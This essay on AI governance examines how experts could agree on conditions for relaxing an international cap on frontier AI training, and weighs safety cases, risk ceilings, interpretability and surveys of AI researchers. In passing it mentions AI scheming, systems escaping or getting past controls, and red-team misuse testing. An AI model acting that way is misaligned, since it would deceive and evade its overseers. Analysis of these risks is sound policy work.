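# Dialogue between AI experts as a way to reach agreement on when AI development may safely continue

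## What is being proposed, and what do the terms mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Researchers, campaigners and, more recently, some of the companies that build these systems have proposed slowing or halting their development until it becomes safer. Such a proposal needs a limit and a rule for loosening it, which sets out what must be true before development may continue and who decides whether it is true. In July 2026, Lennart Finke suggested in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper on treaty design, that AI experts could soon agree on these conditions, and that they would agree faster by talking with one another than by filling in questionnaires.

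On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI developers commit to common limits on their models. He would measure the limits partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and keep them in place until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone", as Reuters reported in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. He left the milestone for an industry standard to define. He also did not give a figure for the first limit or a start date, as Bloomberg noted in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

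Eight days later Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, announced a delay of at least six weeks in the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and of alignment, which is roughly how reliably a model does what its makers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Anthropic will therefore judge for itself whether it has met the standard it set. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier,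 Part 2"* (2026) that getting to very low risk would take many years of slowdown and probably an international deal.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition must hold before development may continue, but it may not be enough. A sufficient condition is enough once it holds. For example, a traveller needs a valid passport to board an international flight, but also needs a ticket, and has to get through security and reach the gate before it closes. Together these conditions look sufficient, but the traveller could still be refused a seat if the airline has overbooked the plane. Lists of sufficient conditions tend to go wrong in this way because the people writing them have to think of everything.

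Necessary conditions are much easier to agree on than sufficient ones. Two experts who differ widely about the dangers of AI can both accept that developers must, for example, protect their models from theft, because the more worried expert can still ask for more. To accept a sufficient condition, that expert would have to agree that nothing important is missing.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from late 2025 with more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban is "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support. Read literally, both conditions are necessary, but meeting them would not guarantee that the ban ends. Because expert consensus is a separate condition, anyone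 who takes the letter seriously has a reason to ask how experts could reach it.

The same idea appears in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists "an established consensus" on whether alignment methods work among the possible conditions for lifting restrictions, and leaves the exact details open. An older scheme does have the form of a sufficient condition. In Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pauses certain work, and other developers pause related work. They all resume after someone has analysed the capabilities and put "adequate safety precautions" in place. When they may resume therefore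 depends on what counts as "adequate", and people who disagree about AI risk will disagree about that too.

### The agreement that Finke recommends

Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition that, once met, loosens the limits in an international agreement. In his example, the NATO states and China agree to cap training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train one model, and raise the cap in steps as the conditions are met.

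The cap builds on the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the draft's limit. Since no developer could repeat a run of that size under such a cap, pressure to loosen it would probably start early.

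Compute is also only a proxy for danger. Governments can locate and count chips, but nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is. Finke notes that a limit that captured the risks directly might not need conditions for relaxing it. A compute cap needs them because a given amount of compute may turn out to be safe once researchers understand AI better.

Finke compares several types of condition on four criteria: accuracy, verifiability, respect for the sovereignty of states, and precedent in earlier treaties. He rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy, since five years can pass without any progress on safety. Progress in preparedness, such as better methods for checking what a model will do, rates high on accuracy, but it has little precedent and an adequate level is hard to specify. He proposes starting with a time limit and using the time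 to specify that level.

The agreement Finke recommends runs for five years, during which the signatories set up a new organisation to draft the relaxation conditions. These must address rogue AI (systems that escape human control), catastrophic misuse by people, and catastrophic developments in society. The parties must accept the organisation's draft. Finke expects some governments to worry about AI much more than others, and he wants to avoid conditions that are too lax or too strict. If the parties cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state may also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke includes this clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might build frontier AI.

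Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer. Its signatories did not yet know which limits they needed, so they committed to research, and binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI moves too fast to wait for limits, so he would apply them from the start and settle the terms for lifting them later. Other proposals give the decision to a different body. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), for example, would give a network of AI safety institutes the power to pause development.

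A weak point of the five-year plan is that the extension requires agreement, so a deadlock seems to end the limits, and a government that wants the cap gone could hold out. Negotiators would be in a better position if they started from conditions that experts on all sides already accepted. Finke goes further and writes that the organisation might become unnecessary once experts agree on what adequate preparedness is. Its main task is to write that specification, which nobody can do today. If American and Chinese experts already shared one, governments could put it straight into the treaty and skip the waiting period, but they would still need somebody to check whether the conditions hold.

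### The claim about dialogue

In one paragraph of his suggestions for future work, Finke writes that a consensus on sufficient conditions for continuing AI development "could be reached in the near future". As a simple first step, he suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about what they believe the risks are and which methods look most promising against each. He expects that such a survey would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority, though it might also reveal unexpected common ground. He thinks that beliefs about AI risk will converge as the risks become more apparent, and that dialogue between experts, as opposed to a "passive assessment" of their views, "would likely accelerate consensus".

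Finke gives no evidence for that last statement. He cites no experiment and no historical case, and he does not describe the kind of dialogue he has in mind. (In fairness, it is an aside in a paper about something else.)

Here, a passive survey means a questionnaire that experts answer separately, without seeing or answering one another's reasons. A structured dialogue is an exchange of reasons under set rules, which fix who takes part, which questions they discuss and how they record their judgements. A conference panel is a dialogue in the loose sense, but it usually ends without anyone recording whether any participant has changed their mind. A survey records positions well, and a repeated survey can show whether they are converging, but it gives experts no chance to put an objection to a colleague and hear the reply.

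### Agreement on a belief, a decision or a procedure

Consensus means general agreement in a group. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, by the political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), distinguishes agreement on values, on beliefs about what a policy will do, and on which policy to choose. Its example is the Bloomfield Track, a disputed road through protected rainforest in northern Australia. One group, labelled the Pragmatists, cared most about access for the local community and believed that the road served this best, so they wanted to keep it open. Someone who shared that value but doubted that the road served it best could want the road closed.

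AI experts would agree on a belief if most of them thought that a certain test reliably catches models that deceive their developers, and on a decision if most of them recommended continuing development once a model passes the test. To get from the belief to the decision, they must also judge how much risk is acceptable and in return for what. Two experts may put the chance of a disaster at one in a hundred, and one may find that tolerable while the other finds it outrageous.

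Agreement on a procedure concerns who decides and how. For example, participants in the University of Oxford's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. A group can agree on this without knowing where the thresholds should be.

People can also reach a decision without sharing beliefs. Dryzek and Niemeyer discuss the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral outlooks support the same basic institutions, each for their own reasons. Dryzek and Niemeyer doubt that this is possible when the differences are very deep. It might be possible for a treaty, since one government could accept a relaxation condition because it fears rogue AI and another because it fears terrorists with AI-designed weapons.

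Finke's paragraph partly conflates two kinds of agreement. He expects beliefs about risk to converge, but his treaty requires a decision on what is enough for AI development to continue, and experts could share the beliefs without ever reaching that decision. His five-year plan requires less agreement at first, because the signatories only have to agree on a procedure for writing the conditions.

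### Convergence through evidence and through discussion

If the risks of AI become more apparent, for example through a serious accident or a run of clear test results, experts may come to agree without discussing them. Finke uses the word "accelerate", and discussion accelerates agreement only if it adds something to the evidence everybody would have seen anyway.

Suppose fifty experts answer a questionnaire in January, meet every month, and give much more similar answers in December. If an AI system caused a disaster in July, the experts may have converged because of the disaster and not the meetings. To find out, one would need a second group of similar experts who followed the same news but never met.

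Citizens' juries and assemblies give people new information and get them talking within the same few days, so it is hard for researchers to tell which of the two changed a participant's mind. *Does talking matter?*, a study of one citizens' assembly, used comparison groups for this reason. *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer's analysis of a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue, found that jurors' attitudes changed more in the information phase than in the formal discussion. On this account, the jurors did much of their deliberating by thinking on their own.

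A randomised experiment in and around New Haven, Connecticut, suggests the opposite. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) had half the participants discuss revenue sharing and then an airport expansion, and the other half discuss them in reverse order, so that after the first round only one half had discussed each topic. J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, attributes most of the change in views on revenue sharing to the discussions themselves rather than to the invitation, the briefing materials or casual conversation. The effect on views about the airport was smaller, probably because people had already heard and talked a lot about it.

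The participants in both studies were members of the public, and people can change their attitudes without reaching agreement. Still, AI risk in general looks more like the airport case, since many experts have argued about it for years and more discussion may not change their views much. The exact conditions for raising a compute cap are a newer subject, so discussion could have more effect there.

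## What could experts accept as enough to go on?

Experts trying to write such conditions would have little to build on. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a worldwide pause in frontier AI development and acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore complained in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (2026) that the company answered none of these questions. Hahn asked, for example, how well researchers would need to understand how an AI system works internally before development could resume, and who would check that they did.

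### Finke's criteria and ratings

In Finke's sense, a condition is accurate if it captures the real level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy its wording and other people try to keep the limits in place. It is verifiable if everybody can tell that it holds from evidence that all the parties trust. It preserves sovereignty if a government keeps a plausible way out in case it changes its mind about AI. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent in earlier treaties. This order rests on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic benefits from it.

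| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for loosening the limits | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
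| Conditions to be specified later | n/a | n/a | High | Medium |

These ratings are one author's rough judgements. For an agreement with no condition, Finke rates precedent as low in his text but medium in his table. Only progress in preparedness rates high on accuracy, but that row includes a committee's opinion, a mathematical proof and a timed test. The row has a single "medium" for verifiability, even though anyone with access to the model can repeat a test but not a committee's opinion. Finke does not recommend any of these specific conditions, and he warns that none of them would be enough by itself.

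### Approval by experts

The signatories could appoint a council of AI safety experts and loosen the limits when it approves. Deciding what the council should vote on is harder than counting its votes. Finke considers asking it how likely a catastrophe such as human extinction is over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. If ending the agreement would barely raise the figure, the agreement could end. (As printed, his rule is reversed and would end the agreement when it is substantially lowering the risk.) A government that worried mainly about unemployment might then have to obey a council that worried mainly about rogue AI, and governments that foresee this will be less willing to sign. Whoever picks the members would also largely determine the council's answer.

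Suppose a treaty lets development continue once experts agree that it is safe. Each expert must then decide what she would need to see before agreeing. Her answer can't be "agreement among experts", at least not if all her colleagues give the same answer, because that would be circular. Each expert needs a standard that does not refer to the others, and the treaty does not provide one.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 has this problem, because it does not define "broad scientific consensus" or specify whose opinion counts. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", but "adequate" also needs defining. Pollsters can measure the Statement's other condition, strong public buy-in, but much of the public seems to be waiting for scientists to agree. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders,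 Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that in an American poll the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement, 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

Scher and colleagues avoid most of the circularity because the consensus they have in mind is about whether alignment methods work. An expert can judge that from experiments, without first asking what everyone else thinks. Their other possible conditions are a years-long record of solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. They also say world leaders may want progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. They think a five-year pause might be too short for all this, and they want governments to be ready for one that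 lasts decades.

Relying on a track record is a problem because the treaty's proponents expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, which the treaty would forbid anyone to build. Researchers could succeed on weaker models for years without encountering the problems that matter most.

### Results that researchers could deliver

A council could instead have the narrower job of judging whether researchers have solved problems the signatories chose in advance. Finke compares such a list to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is right, but questions about AI safety are seldom so clearly defined. The signatories would also have to be confident that the list left nothing out.

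The closest thing to a mathematical condition is a proof that a system is safe. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that researchers extract the algorithm a neural network has learned, write the safety requirements formally, and prove that the algorithm meets them. A computer can check such a proof, so governments would not have to trust one another's scientists. Finke suggests demanding these proofs for a class of systems that could deliver a good part of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI, since a proof about a toy system would not help much. He also notes that many developers treat the goal as intractable. Even a correct proof covers only the requirements that researchers wrote down, and it is fairly easy to state formally that a system never contacts an address outside a given list but harder to state that it never helps anyone do serious harm.

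Tests of resistance to misuse are much closer to current practice. The organisers pay skilled testers to try for a fixed time to make a system produce harmful content, and the system passes if none of them succeeds. In Finke's example, a study by Zou and colleagues (2025), testers spent about 3,000 hours in total on ten test cases. No tester succeeded on all ten, but many succeeded on some. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

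An independent laboratory could run such a test, and the result would be hard to dispute, but a pass depends on how hard the testers tried. A million users would reach a combined 3,000 hours after about eleven seconds each, though few of them would be trying to break anything. Experts who liked this condition would still have to agree on the number of hours, the skill of the testers and how capable the tested system must be, and people who disagree about the danger will probably disagree about those too.

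Such tests also don't show whether a model would turn against its developers. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, aim to list all the "features", or distinct concepts, that make up a model's computation. If the list were complete and explained the model's outputs well, researchers could look for dangerous plans directly. Other teams could check the list if the developer gave them access to the model. However, Finke acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of a complete and satisfactory explanation. Explaining 99% of a model's behaviour would be a great achievement, but while one expert might accept that, another might worry that rare dangerous behaviour lay in the remaining 1%.

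Preparedness also includes planning for effects outside the laboratory. A treaty might require each government to submit a plan, in a set format, for job losses and other upheavals. It is easy to check that a government has submitted a plan, but much harder to tell whether the plan would work.

### Quiet years and a joint project

Governments could also loosen the limits after a period without serious AI incidents. One existing tracker counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Finke points out that somebody who wants to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. More importantly, an incident-free period under a cap shows at most that capped systems are fairly safe, but before raising the cap, governments need to know whether systems above it would be safe. Such a period doesn't even show that capped systems are safe from rare disasters. If the chance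 of a disaster were 10% a year, five years in a row without one would still be more likely than not.

His rating of "high" for how easily this condition can be verified seems generous. He himself notes that it may be unclear whether an incident is the fault of the AI system, its user or its maker. The main public databases also depend on voluntary reports (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*), so a low count may only mean that many incidents went unreported.

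A shared international project differs from the other conditions because it changes who develops AI. Companies that would like to slow down fear that their rivals will overtake them, and a single project would remove that pressure. Governments could easily verify that the project exists, but they may find it hard to create because it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any one member. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

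The project would also need its own rule for when to proceed. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), which proposes a multinational consortium, would require developers to demonstrate by verifiable criteria that a critical system is safe before they build it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) has the project's board approve red lines on what automated research systems may do. Under both proposals, someone must still decide what is safe enough, although a body with no competitors could take longer to decide.

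Some advocates of slowing down prefer many projects to a single one. The AI Futures Project recommends a "verified slowdown" in which many companies in several countries scale up slowly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). One expert may therefore require something that another would rather avoid.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given setting. The British nuclear industry introduced it formally in 1965, and engineers now use it for cars, aircraft and tall buildings, among other things. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI and described four kinds of argument. A developer may argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one. If the system could get past the controls, the developer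 has to argue that it can be trusted not to. For much more powerful systems, the developer may have to rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

Regulators or independent assessors would check the case. This format is useful to experts who disagree, because a sceptic can point to the step she rejects and her colleagues can then look for evidence about it. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* quotes Lucas Texeira and colleagues, who think safety cases could help basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers work together.

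Safety engineers are less impressed by the safety cases that AI researchers have produced so far. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that these mostly address whether to release a finished model, and rely on developers having tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, and test flights are only part of the argument for its safety. Without that history, a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a document that approves a decision somebody has already made. This is a problem for treaty negotiators, who have to decide whether anyone may start building the next model, because evidence from testing that model would come too late.

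Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, worries that someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons why it is not. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), he also doubts that any company could write a very strong safety case quickly. The company would have to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and he thinks known methods are unlikely to provide enough evidence for that.

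Safety cases may also go out of date. In *AI 2040*, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, researchers discover how to make models that keep learning after release. Safety cases in that world rest on studying a model before release, so the discovery would invalidate the whole approach. The Chinese regulators think the new method is fine, while the American regulators and the outside assessors find it scary. A similar disagreement is plausible in reality.

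A safety case also needs an outside standard for what counts as acceptable. Its conclusion is that a system is "acceptably" safe, and experts who accept every step of the argument may still disagree about that standard.

### A limit on the probability of catastrophe

Other industries decide what is safe enough by setting numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues, who cite both examples, observe that AI companies mostly use capability levels as a stand-in for risk.

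The AI Futures Project has proposed capping the existential risk that each frontier AI company may run at, for example, 1% per month, as judged by outside assessors. That comes to about 11% over a year, which is over a thousand times the British nuclear limit, even though the nuclear limit concerns ordinary deaths rather than an existential catastrophe.

Assessors could agree on a risk limit and still disagree about whether a model meets it, because they would have little evidence for estimating the risk. Engineers have long records of how often valves and engines fail, but no such records exist for loss of control over AI. Two assessors who both accept the 1% limit could look at the same model and put its monthly risk at 0.1% and 10%.

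*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much depends on how fast safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. Gan, an economist, models a company in the last stage before its AI beats top experts at nearly everything, a stage that would take 18 months at full speed. Without further safety work, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. At 2.9 months per halving, with all the company's computing power on safety, this takes just over 17 months. The company has 30 months at most, because a rival would catch up if it fell more than 12 months behind schedule. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings alone would take more than 34 months, and the company could not meet both the risk limit and the deadline. His inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not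 measurements. Still, the model shows that experts could agree on a risk limit and disagree widely about how long it would delay development.

### Why the requirements pile up

Because every candidate falls short somewhere, cautious experts will want several at once. A package satisfies every expert only if it contains every requirement that any of them demands, which is the union of their sets of requirements. For red lines, the behaviours or capabilities that AI must never have, the prohibitions that all the experts support are the intersection of their lists, meaning those that appear on every list.

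To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are ten possible requirements and each expert independently demands each one with a probability of 0.3. A single expert then demands three on average. The combined list from n experts averages 10 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) requirements, which is about 8.3 for five experts and 9.99 for twenty. A longer list is harder to satisfy because developers have to meet every requirement on it. If each requirement independently had an 80% chance of being met within five years, a list of three would be met in full about half the time and a list of ten about one time in nine.

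The set of bans that all the experts support shrinks just as quickly. If each expert would ban each of ten behaviours with a probability of 0.9, twenty experts would have only about 1.2 bans in common on average. But they can still sign a single shared ban without giving up their other worries, which probably helps to explain why scientists' meetings have produced red lines. By contrast, if a package includes only nine of the ten requirements, some expert will consider it unsafe.

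Real experts read the same papers and learn from the same teachers, so their requirements overlap, and the combined list grows more slowly than in the example, where requirements are chosen at random. But some requirements conflict. If one expert insists on a single global project and another on several independent ones, no package satisfies both.

Discussion can shorten the package by showing that a requirement is redundant. An expert who wants a separate test for hidden goals might drop it if a colleague convinced her that a full account of the model's features would reveal them anyway. Discussion can also lengthen the package when someone raises a risk the others had missed, such as models that keep learning. Under a rule of unanimity, adding a requirement is easier than removing one, because a new requirement needs the support of only one expert, while an existing one stays until every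 expert who demands it is persuaded to drop it (six of the twenty, on average, in the example). So discussion could easily leave a group further from a sufficient package than before, even if everyone understood the problem better.

A two-thirds rule doesn't help much. Suppose a package passes if it satisfies at least fourteen of the twenty experts. Up to six can then be left unsatisfied, and since each requirement has about six supporters, the group can usually drop only the one or two least popular. If each requirement instead needs support from two thirds of the experts, the package in this example will almost always be empty. Under the first version, the package is still judged by each expert's own standard, while the second leaves out any danger that worries only a minority. Under either version, the experts left unsatisfied are likely to be the most worried ones, because their lists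 are the longest.

### Agreeing on when to stop

Some people would instead ask what should make everyone stop. *An AGI emergency eject criteria consensus*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for at least 70% of AI researchers to agree on which properties of an AI system would justify a complete halt to AI development. Laboratories could then try to demonstrate those properties in harmless toy systems, and governments would recognise the warning signs when they came. The writer followed up with a questionnaire, *'AI Emergency Eject Criteria' Survey*, under which a reader later asked what had become of the project. *Agreement on AGI canary signals* (2023) similarly argues that individuals should name in advance an event that they don't expect and that would make them reconsider, so that other people can hold them to it.

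It is easier to say what would be enough to stop than what would be enough to continue, because an expert can name one alarming sign without listing everything else that could go wrong. But requiring more experts to agree delays the stop. Suppose that a hundred experts differ only in how capable a system would have to be before they called for a halt. If 70% must agree, the halt comes only when the seventieth most cautious expert is alarmed, after the 69 more cautious experts have wanted to stop for some time.

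An agreed stopping point may also be taken as permission for everything short of it. A company whose model was just below the point could claim that it was doing what the experts allowed, even if most of them thought it reckless. The drafters could state that being below the stopping point does not imply approval, and keep other safeguards in force there. I doubt that companies in a race would take much notice of the statement, so the other safeguards would have to be strong enough to restrain them without it.

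Scher and colleagues have a more basic objection to waiting for a sign of danger, which is that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities. Once a developer has trained such a model, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. They therefore want development to stop well before dangerous capabilities appear. Anyone who stops will also need a rule for starting again. The AI company Magic, for example, has promised to pause development in the worst case until it has "mitigated or contained" a dangerous capability, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the company for not explaining how much mitigation would be enough.

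## What do surveys of AI researchers show, and what can they not do?

Most AI researchers think their field should take catastrophic risks seriously, but they disagree about how big those risks are. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how far they agreed with nine statements. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 17% that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and 43% that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These views are compatible, because someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still want people to work on it. This means a treaty negotiator can learn very little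 from the 77% about what these experts would require before development continues.

Field came closer to that question by asking when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The options ran from "never" to "as fast as possible", and none let respondents name a condition. There was little consensus within or between professions. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon".

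Many respondents did not know basic ideas from safety research. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the term. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents who knew that concept well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

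Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety.

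### Worries, forecasts and pauses

Existential risk is the main worry of very few researchers. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 AI paper authors' free-text answers about their single biggest worry. About 3% wrote about existential risk, 11% about malicious use and 7% about jobs. Another 4% wrote about alignment and control, a separate category that overlaps with existential risk. The answers date from June and July 2024, so opinions may have shifted since.

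In an older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues got answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This finding is compatible with the previous result, despite the apparent clash, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. The older survey is more relevant to anyone writing relaxation conditions, since an expert may insist on protection against a danger that isn't her top worry.

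The most detailed recent figures come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a panel of 339 experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel includes highly cited scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and the experts' own uncertainty accounted for the rest. For example, a quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than a 30% chance. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average, so most of the disagreement is within professions.

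In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Asking about slow and rapid progress separately helps because two experts may seem to disagree about danger when they only disagree about speed. Such experts could accept the same condition for a very capable system, even if one of them doubted that anyone would build it soon.

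Hardly anyone has asked researchers about the terms of a pause. The closest example is a survey of 475 people for a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). In it, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. Yet 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. A respondent could oppose the pause because she thinks AGI is far off, expects other countries to ignore the pause, or considers today's mechanisms good enough. A negotiator would need to know which, because someone who thinks AGI is far off might accept a strict condition that applies only to future systems, while someone satisfied with today's mechanisms would see no need for it.

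Experts agree more readily on what companies should do. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), Schuett and colleagues found broad agreement among governance experts on safety practices for companies that try to build AGI. These practices may be necessary for AI development to continue safely, but they are not sufficient.

### How far the wording moves the answers

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. These dates should be close, because an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, and the researchers don't know why they are so far apart. The questions also differed in other ways. For example, the second group first had to consider four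 specific jobs, including truck driver and surgeon.

The forecasts also depended on the question format. Some respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, while others were given years and asked for probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. The forecast for tasks moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Changing the format between rounds of a repeated survey could therefore shift the forecast more than that year of AI progress did.

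Answers to even a good survey question can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the description of AI progress. It first reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance experts gave to rapid progress by 2030, and later corrected the wording. Someone sure that progress will be moderate would still answer about 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

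Experts who disagree about a condition for relaxing limits on AI may be reading it differently. "Would you accept more powerful AI once it is proven safe?" and "Should the limits stay until AI is proven safe?" describe nearly the same rule, but the first draws attention to the permission and the second to the ban. A careful survey would give each version to a random half of the respondents. If the two halves differed by twenty points, a ten-point difference between countries would be weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

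### Who answers

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten replied. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that figure includes everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 4.3% of those invited.

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone who ignored the email disagreed, the true share would be 8%, and if they all agreed, it would be 98%. Both extremes are very unlikely, but a moderate bias is enough to mislead. For example, if half of all researchers are worried about AI and they are twice as likely to answer as the rest, two thirds of the answers will come from worried researchers. Inviting ten times as many researchers would make the result look more precise without reducing this bias.

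Grace and colleagues checked for this problem and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but it can't show how those who didn't respond would have answered. A public event on AI risk at Harvard University is an extreme case of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, the audience put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad at 50.5% on average. Researchers who answered a very similar question in the 2023 survey gave an average of 16.2%. The audience answered more than two years later, and the wording was slightly different, but much of the gap probably arose because people who fear AI are more likely to attend such an event.

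The researchers' median answer to that question was 5%. Their average was about three times as high because a minority gave very high numbers. A journalist could truthfully report either figure as the expert view.

### What a single probability hides

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities of doom, because such questions conceal researchers' uncertainty and treat them as if they could foresee the future. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, would keep the question but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

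Lohn explains the point with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of only one star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to the degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two comes from not knowing what is on the hidden sides. Going by the visible sides alone, you might put the chance of a star at 1/3, but that single number doesn't show the gap.

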